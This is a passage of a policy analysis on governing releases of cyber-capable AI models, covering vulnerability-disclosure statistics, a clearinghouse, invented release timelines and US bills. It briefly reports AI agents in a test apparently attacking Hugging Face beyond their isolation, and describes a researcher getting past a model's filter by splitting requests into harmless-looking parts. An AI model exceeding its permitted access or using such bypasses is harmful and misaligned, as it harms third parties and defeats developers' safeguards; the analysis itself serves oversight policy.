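Voluntary vetting has been tried the most, through CAISI's agreements with developers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements by May. There is no public record of CISA using its emergency fund because of a CAISI finding, so the part of the plan that would help small organisations remains untested.

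Companies have also tried differential access and phased release, through Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says Anthropic's donations were meant to help open-source maintainers respond to the change. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that the head start from access would be wasted unless someone also sorts the findings, turns them into usable advice and distributes the results. That fits the experience of maintainers who already have more genuine reports than they can handle.

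The US government tried part of coordinated disclosure under President Biden, whose 2023 order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order, and no permanent coordinator for dangerous capabilities has replaced that arrangement since. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have adopted Aspen Digital's public debate, BSA's common process, the American Action Forum's working groups or the contract condition.

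### An invented release in 30 days

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a cyber-capable model on day 30. In tests, the model found 40 flaws in an image-decoding library and built working exploits for 12 of them. Two volunteers maintain the library, which is part of a popular browser and many hospital scanners.

CISA coordinates the consultation and CAISI tests the model. The other participants are the two maintainers, the browser maker, an independent security researcher, and associations representing hospitals and water utilities. Larkfield pays the maintainers and the researcher for their time through CISA. A rival developer may send technical evidence to CISA but doesn't see the release plan. Larkfield makes the final decision.

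| Days | Who acts | Documents | Written reply due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Larkfield | Release plan for all participants; test results for CAISI and CISA; flaw reports for the maintainers and browser maker only | CISA lists the participants and their conflicts of interest by day 3 |
| 4–12 | CAISI and the participants | Test summary; estimates of repair and installation times | Larkfield says what it accepts or disputes by day 15 |
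| 16–23 | Larkfield, then the participants | Revised plan by day 20; comments by day 23 | Larkfield answers every remaining objection by day 26 |
| 27–29 | Any participant | Request for reconsideration | A committee of Larkfield's board answers by day 29 |
| 30 | Larkfield | Decision with reasons; public summary without details of the flaws | None |

The maintainers can repair six flaws a week. They start with the 12 that the model can exploit and finish on day 15. Most browser users receive the update within another 14 days, by day 29. Repairing the other 28 flaws would take until day 48. The maintainers object to the release date because a better method might let the model exploit those 28 too.

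In its reply on day 15, Larkfield agrees to pay for two engineers, who double the rate of repair starting on day 16. The maintainers can now finish the repairs on day 32, and browser users will have all of them by day 46. Larkfield's revised plan keeps the public release on day 30, with a filter that blocks requests about the library. The researcher shows that users can get past the filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. On day 26 Larkfield accepts the objection and moves the public release to day 46, but keeps the release to vetted defenders on day 30.

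The hospital association asks Larkfield to delay the release until day 212 because its members need 180 days to update their scanners. Larkfield refuses because a comparable open-weight model will probably appear by then, and because other defenders need the model sooner. It offers to pay for advice on blocking the scanners' outgoing connections while hospitals wait for the update. The association asks the board committee to reconsider. On day 29, the committee upholds the refusal in writing, so the hospitals know the reasons for it. They then have 17 days to protect the scanners before the public gets the model.

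The timetable would be much harder to keep if CAISI found a general way past the model's safeguards on day 27. Larkfield might fix the fault in two days, but participants would have no time to comment and CAISI might have no time to test the fix. Larkfield would have to extend the consultation or give vetted defenders a model whose repaired safeguards only its own staff had checked.

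## How would experience after a release inform the next decision?

A feedback mechanism lets people report the effects of one release so that others can use those reports in later decisions. The data must be comparable across releases and reach someone who can act on it. CISA already runs something like this for patching. It keeps a public list of flaws it knows attackers are using and sets federal agencies a deadline for repairing each one. On 9 November it listed a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and gave agencies three days to repair it, according to the November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). No comparable system yet uses reports of harm from one model to inform decisions about who may use the next.

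### What to count

In May, Uren suggested that the US government watch for a while before regulating. He wanted officials to learn how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the number is rising or falling, and whether vendors patch them. He also asked what people can find with older and open-weight models, and whether the leading developers are acting responsibly.

Firefox offers one of the few comparisons between two models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla then fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many. Some of that increase may come from a longer or better organised search, since Provos got much better results from older models by improving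 the software around them. A fairer test would run each new model on the same code with the same budget.

Severity is harder to compare because it depends on who rates the flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If a regulator used Claude's ratings for one release and the maintainers' for the next, severe flaws would seem to have become much rarer even if nothing else had changed.

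### What Project Glasswing found

On 22 May Anthropic published early results in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and Cloudflare had found 400 of them. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. Its models identify possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms try to reproduce them, reject the false ones and write reports for maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that check. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early totals in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

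| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed on review | 1,587 (only candidates the model rated severe) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about 3.

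Many of the reports are recent, which makes the patched share look worse than it is. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws in more than five months, well beyond the usual 90-day disclosure period. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes and some of the early reports were duplicates. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

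Nobody can answer Uren's question about each release from these figures, because Anthropic combines the findings of Mythos Preview with those of its other models. The trend is also unreliable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Someone who saw only the totals might think Anthropic had reported fewer flaws.

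### Can outsiders check the figures?

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. This is a problem, although publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger where it publishes a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can check that they match the hash.

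The ledger still doesn't establish how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed in November, while Anthropic claims 629. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, had found a similar mismatch in September. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat its count.

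Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, and VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders found these flaws in order to fix them before attackers could use them, so the low number might equally mean that the project is working.

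The number does help set priorities. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in 2026 had been added to CISA's list of exploited flaws by mid-November. A decision-maker who counted every flaw equally would mostly be counting flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

### Where repair falls behind

In May Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down its reports. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average can include only patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 will take.

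Checking reports also takes time. Anthropic found that outside reviewers could not keep up, and in October it launched a service called OSS Scanner, which VulnCheck says leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They accepted six of those, about a quarter, as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected the other 19. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a real bug as valid even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Curl's experience may also be unusual.

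A report of a flaw can arrive too late to be useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. OpenSSH's developers have several times seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found, and they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast partly because they were fixing their own software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. But faster repairs create more work for the people who install them. The October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) expressed sympathy for the administrators who have to test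 and deploy all these updates.

None of this seems to have decided when the public got a similar model. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and that it would go ahead once it had developed them. By 12 June it had released Fable 5. Anthropic's stated condition was about safeguards, so the company could meet it while most of the severe flaws it had reported remained unpatched.

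### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, by 2 July, with help from the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants didn't duplicate one another's work. It was also to check the results and decide which repairs and patches should come first. The government announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the clearinghouse was already operating.

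Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says Gold Eagle then sends them to vendors through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Removing duplicates could spare maintainers some work, given how many Anthropic found among its own reports. But participation is voluntary, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* warns that success depends on companies trusting the system enough to share their findings.

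At the launch of Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered such promises overblown, but said the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that the Treasury Secretary told a House committee on 15 September that his department's mandate was with the financial sector, and that it was trying to share what it had learned with other sectors through Gold Eagle. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many repairs followed.

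The agencies that run the clearinghouse also designed the voluntary review of new models, so they could use the clearinghouse's data to decide, for example, how long trusted partners need with the next model. But the order doesn't require them to, and it gives maintainers no way to find out whether they did.

### An early-warning system modelled on banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a system that would connect reports to restrictions. It borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which banks must hold more capital when they take more risk and regulators look for dangers building up across the industry. The proposal covers models that companies use internally and leaves public releases for a later phase.

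One layer of the system handles warnings through a government coordinator, similar to the one IAPS proposed in 2024. People would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control, and working groups would prepare responses in advance. Mehta adds a search for patterns across companies, such as one technique defeating two developers' safeguards in the same period. This search could have helped in June, when Anthropic claimed that the weaknesses behind the export-control order were common to other models.

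The other layer sets the restrictions, using three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{Compute at risk} = C \times A \times R$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many systems and users it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

Another measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester count as 1,000 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if the tester can only send it requests. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A developer with poor results would have to accept more audits, tighter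 network isolation or slower deployment. The requirements would also tighten when abilities across the industry were rising quickly.

Mehta has not tested the system and concedes that it could give false assurance by making rough estimates look rigorous. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the risk. A developer would probably have estimated the reach of agents in a closed test as close to zero, and multiplying by a number that small would make even the most capable model look harmless. Mehta proposes a minimum value of *R* for very capable models to prevent this, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.

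### How soon did OpenAI know?

This kind of warning system depends on developers noticing what their models do. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of the attack and discovery.

| Event | Date | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
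| Attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 26 August | 46 |

Reporting laws usually set a deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident, which in this case was a week after the attack ended. Even New York's 72-hour limit, had it been in force and covered the attack, would have given OpenAI until 23 July. Such deadlines also let companies that monitor their models poorly report later, because they learn of incidents later. A regulator should therefore record how long a company took to discover an incident as well as how long it then took to report it.

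The attack affected OpenAI's later decisions. The company rewrote its safety framework and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. OpenAI, which had caused the harm, also decided what to learn from it.

An independent investigation can put more pressure on a company. Uren recalls that a US review board blamed a serious breach at Microsoft on a "cascade of security failures", and that Microsoft's chief executive soon told all staff that security was the top priority. Australia announced a similar board in May, but the law bars it from assigning blame, which Uren thinks will weaken it. He would let the board assign blame but protect its reports from use in lawsuits. Australian law already prevents transport accident investigators' reports from being used as evidence in civil or criminal proceedings.

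Giving AI incident reports the same protection could ease a dispute over liability. Companies may report less if their reports could help someone sue them, but Bessent told Congress that holding AI developers liable was the best way to make them careful. With that protection, a victim could still sue but would have to prove the case with other evidence.

### A rule for widening access

Suppose the invented company Larkfield must release its next model in steps. It starts with 10,000 vetted accounts, and a regulator checks two numbers every 30 days:

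$$P = \frac{\text{severe flaws patched}}{\text{severe flaws reported}} \qquad M = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{confirmed misuse cases}}{\text{accounts}}$$

Larkfield may admit the next, larger group if *P* is at least 70% and *M* is no more than 2. If *M* rises above 5, it must remove the most recently admitted group, or suspend the riskiest features if there is only one group. Otherwise access stays as it is. The gap between 2 and 5 keeps one extra case from shutting out thousands of users who had just been admitted.

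At the first check, maintainers have patched 600 of 1,000 severe flaws (*P* = 60%) and Larkfield has confirmed four cases of misuse (*M* = 4), so access stays the same. Larkfield wants to widen access, and it could improve these numbers in several ways without making anyone much safer.

| What Larkfield does | New result | What happens to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rates 150 unpatched flaws as moderate | *P* = 600/850, or 71% | The flaws remain |
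| Withholds reports of those 150 flaws from the start | *P* = 600/850, or 71% | Maintainers don't know about them |
| Finds and reports 350 more severe flaws that are easy to patch | *P* = 950/1,350, or 70% | The 350 are fixed, but the original 400 remain |
| Adds 10,000 accounts that nobody uses | *M* = 2 | The four abusers remain |
| Investigates less and confirms only two cases | *M* = 2 | Two abusers go unnoticed |

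Any of the first three combined with either of the last two would let Larkfield widen access. The rule could also penalize an honest company. If Larkfield searched harder and reported 200 more severe flaws, *P* would fall to 50% until maintainers caught up.

The regulator could freeze the list of flaws at each step, so that later discoveries don't affect the count. It could require Larkfield to publish a hash of each finding before the count, as Anthropic does, which would make it harder to drop a flaw from the list unnoticed. Larkfield could still leave a finding unrecorded, so auditors would need access to its test logs. For misuse, the regulator could count only active accounts and accept reports from victims, who may notice an attack before the developer does.

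Outside experts could rate severity, but their time is scarce. Mehta describes how banking regulators handled a similar problem after banks chose favourable assumptions when estimating their own risks. A bank's estimate may now be no lower than 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation. The same minimum would be too low here, because it would allow Larkfield's count of 850 severe flaws, which is 85% of the honest total of 1,000. Mehta also suggests publishing the company's figure next to the standard one, which would at least show that 150 severe flaws were missing from Larkfield's count.

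A 70% threshold might also be unreachable. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so this rule would probably have kept Anthropic's model restricted until comparable open-weight models arrived. The regulator could instead count only flaws for which the model can build a working exploit, which were 12 out of 40 in Larkfield's earlier release. Maintainers could then work on a shorter, more urgent list, but Larkfield would have a reason not to test thoroughly whether its model can exploit the rest.

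## What would the bills before Congress require?

No US law has created a regulator like the one in the Larkfield example. At the start of December 2026, five texts were circulating in Washington that would let federal officials or a judge stop the release of a dangerous model. Any of them would go further than the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

### Five competing texts

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer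 would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

The FRONTIER Act has changed more than the other texts. It began in June as part of a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who invited comments by email before introducing a bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, largely because it would have frozen new state laws on building AI models for three years. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

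Under the July bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and override only those state laws that are weaker than the bill. It would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

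The MONITOR Act, written by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

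Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. If Commerce then wanted to stop a model, it would have to ask a federal judge.

The tables below draw on these accounts and on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). "None described" means the accounts don't mention a provision, though the legal text may contain one.

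| Text | What it covers | Who tests | Time limit | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models, under Commerce regulations | NSA | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER, revised | Frontier developers; in the July bill, duties grow with revenue and resources | Licensed private organisations | None described | Release doesn't depend on approval |
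| MONITOR | Advanced AI models | Private organisations | None described | None described |
| SAFE | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Government evaluators inside companies | None described | None described |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Registered private evaluators | 72 hours to report an imminent danger | Release doesn't depend on approval |

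| Text | Who can block, and on what standard | Appeal | Incident reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out first | None described | None described | Before two House committees |
| FRONTIER, revised | Commerce; in the July bill, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | None described | Required, and broader than in July | July bill in committee, revision published |
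| MONITOR | Commerce, by refusing approval | None described | None described | New Senate bill |
| SAFE | Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | None described | None described | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, for an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A court decides from the start | Major incidents, to Commerce | Private draft |

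The accounts of the bills describe no duty to consult software maintainers, hospitals or other affected groups before a release. Outsiders might be able to comment when Commerce writes its regulations under the American AI Security Act, unless it again claims the exemption from public comment that it cited in 2015. Even if Commerce invited comments, they would cover only the general rules, not whether a particular model was ready for release.

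### Who should examine the model?

Gottheimer's case for the NSA is that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is a good one, because a tester who knows which foreign groups are attacking power companies, and how, can judge better than an outsider what a new model would add to their capabilities. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it knows what is useful to an attacker.

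That experience also gives the NSA the same conflict of interest as Britain's GCHQ. While testing a cyber-capable model, the NSA would probably find zero-days in widely used software, and it could argue for keeping some of them secret. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued in May that a review run by intelligence officials and shaped by the industry would be no better than relying on company executives. Hatheway was criticising an earlier plan under which a review might not have blocked anything. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA's findings consequences, but it would leave the review with an intelligence agency.

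A civilian agency would have less reason to keep flaws secret. The Miami Herald reported in May that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted CAISI to lead on mandatory requirements, with a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. Of the five texts, SAFE comes closest to this. The Institute for Security and Technology argued in June that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warned that the strength of a mandatory review would depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with releases. Hiring would be difficult because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, according to Hatheway.

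Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the private model, replies that no legislature can write a test that never needs revising. FRONTIER would instead set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let licensed organisations compete to find better ways of checking whether developers meet it. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, they would assess whether a developer's safety framework and governance are adequate, as well as assessing the model. This would fill a gap in Illinois's law, whose auditors only check that a company followed its own framework.

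The weakness of private testing is that developers may pay the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would allow payment as long as it didn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again. Fathom would have the government revoke an evaluator's licence when its work proves unreliable in practice. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless evaluator could keep a good record for years. If each model it passed had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing 20 models without one.

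Private testing would also start slowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the July version of FRONTIER because the market for assessors would take years to set up, while the bill would immediately and permanently override state laws. Trahan's revision addresses much of this objection by leaving stricter state laws in place. Because there are so few developers to examine, the case for government testers looks stronger for the next few years, provided Congress funds them.

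### Approval, or release unless someone objects

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR requires a developer to get approval, so an unanswered application would presumably keep the model off the market. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft allow the developer to release the model unless someone stops it.

The American AI Security Act would require a developer to submit its model and generally carry out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from being held up indefinitely, but an overworked NSA would let models through without deciding whether they were safe. If the agency could examine three models at a time and five arrived in the same month, two might reach the public without a decision.

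Schiff argued for binding oversight in October, before he published his bill. He said that a company that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors, which makes voluntary promises hard to keep, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has most of the evidence. It is the only one of these methods that reliably works for open weights, because an objection made after publication is too late. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would require developers to keep a way of shutting down advanced systems, but they couldn't use it to shut down downloaded copies.

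The main objection to requiring approval is that officials will be blamed for permitting a harmful release, while few people will notice the damage from a delay. Officials therefore have a reason to wait, even when defenders need the model. Gottheimer tried to address the worry about delay with his deadline, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

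A power to block releases avoids routine delay, but much depends on the standard for using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version of FRONTIER let developers decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent, for example by making a company fix a gap in its precautions. By the time officials can show that an attack is imminent, attackers probably already have the model.

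SAFE would give officials much broader powers. Besides enforcing safety standards, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. SAFE would also require tests before internal use, which addresses the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in rules that apply only at release. SAFE might have missed that attack too, because it happened during a test, but evaluators working inside OpenAI could at least have questioned how the company had isolated the agents. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face could seek compensation.

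### An agency's order or a court's

Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, would let only the Commerce Department act against a model, and only by going to the federal district court in Washington. It would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The department's private letter in June gives Anthropic a reason to want a judge involved.

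If the government needed a court order to impose a halt, it would have to justify the halt to an independent judge before the company lost money. The judge could also ask why the government had singled out one developer for a weakness that others shared. If Commerce orders a halt itself, the company can usually sue, but its product stays off the market during the case. The halt may also end before the court rules, as happened in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5.

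The argument for an agency order is that an official who has followed a model through testing can act within hours, whereas a judge may be seeing this kind of evidence for the first time. Much of that evidence may be classified, and although courts do handle classified evidence, the developer's lawyers might not be allowed to see all of it, which would weaken the protection a hearing is supposed to give.

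Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, according to CNA. His assessment seems fair. Requiring a court order would have protected Anthropic in June, but the high standard for getting one would probably protect developers more than the court's involvement would. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting Commerce halt a model for a week and requiring a judge's agreement for a longer halt.

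### One model under two bills

Suppose the invented company Larkfield has another cyber-capable model, and one of these two texts is already in force. Larkfield submits the model on 1 March and wants to release it on 31 March. Anthropic's draft doesn't require Larkfield to submit the model for approval, so for that text, assume instead that a registered evaluator begins its regular review on 1 March.

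| Date | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | NSA gets the model | Evaluator starts its review |
| 21 March | NSA is still testing | Evaluator finishes and finds an imminent danger |
| 24 March | NSA is still testing | Last day for the evaluator to tell Commerce |
| 30 March | NSA is still testing | Commerce asks a judge to stop the release |
| 31 March | First 30 days end and the NSA takes its extension | Larkfield may release unless the judge has ordered otherwise |
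| 30 April | Extension ends | The court may still be hearing evidence |

Under the American AI Security Act, Larkfield could release the model at the start of May if the NSA hadn't finished its review. Suppose instead that the NSA recommends on 30 April that Larkfield let only vetted customers use the model to build exploits. Larkfield needs ten days to make the change and releases the model on 10 May. But if the regulations treated that change as a substantial modification, the NSA could start another review, which would last until 9 June, or 9 July with an extension. Unless Commerce defined "substantial" carefully, developers would have a reason not to improve their safeguards late in a review.

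AISI estimates that a comparable open-weight model would arrive in four to seven months, so a 60-day review would take up 29% to 50% of that time. Defenders would lose those 60 days only if giving them early access counts as deployment. In that case, the NSA would spend two months finding flaws while the people who could repair them waited for access.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has one day to get an order. This is possible because ordinary federal procedure lets a judge issue a temporary order very quickly, even before hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Commerce would then have to prove its case at a full hearing.

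The outcome could depend on whether the judge counts damage per attack or in total. Suppose the evaluator expects criminals to use the model for 1,000 break-ins that cost $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion limit, but each attack falls far below it. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws. If the draft also borrowed the single-incident rule, Larkfield would probably win, and the judge would have to allow a release that both sides expected to cause $2 billion in damage.

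Timing could matter more than the legal standard. If the evaluator's next regular review weren't due until June, Larkfield could release the model on 31 March, before any registered evaluator had looked at it. Larkfield would still have to test the model and publish a report, but that is close to what California already requires.

### What the new majority changes

None of these texts is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. But Trahan has since begun revising the bill without him. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

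Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings, so Trahan and Schiff will be in a much better position in January than in the autumn. Voters also gave them a reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although many of them may have been more concerned about electricity bills than hacking.

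The new Democratic majority can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and could veto a bill that passed. Democrats with 259 House seats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. This makes Republican sponsors such as Lawler and Maloy more important than the size of the majority suggests. A new AI safety caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three chairs, may help find more.

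Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Gottheimer's bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, so members of both will want a say.

State law could be another source of disagreement. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single national set of rules would be easier for companies to follow, but states might be unable to set stricter requirements than federal law in those areas.

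Even if Congress passed SAFE quickly, most of its measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If President Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the main duties would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Most of the officials who set the limits on AI development would therefore belong to the next administration.

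## How do governments outside the United States get a say?

The bills before Congress would settle which American officials, judges or evaluators could stop a release. But a model that can break into a popular browser can be used to attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio. In October an AI-assisted attack campaign hit the European Commission, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Far fewer countries have the power to build and restrict these models than are exposed to such attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

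### What the EU can demand, and what it can't

The EU's AI Act has given the Commission enforcement powers over the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them. If a company offers a cyber-capable model in the Union, the Commission can:

- ask for information about the model;
- ask for access so that it can evaluate the model;
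- require the company to reduce the risks;
- fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover;
- ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can enforce a request for access because, as CMS points out, it can fine a company that doesn't make its model available for evaluation.

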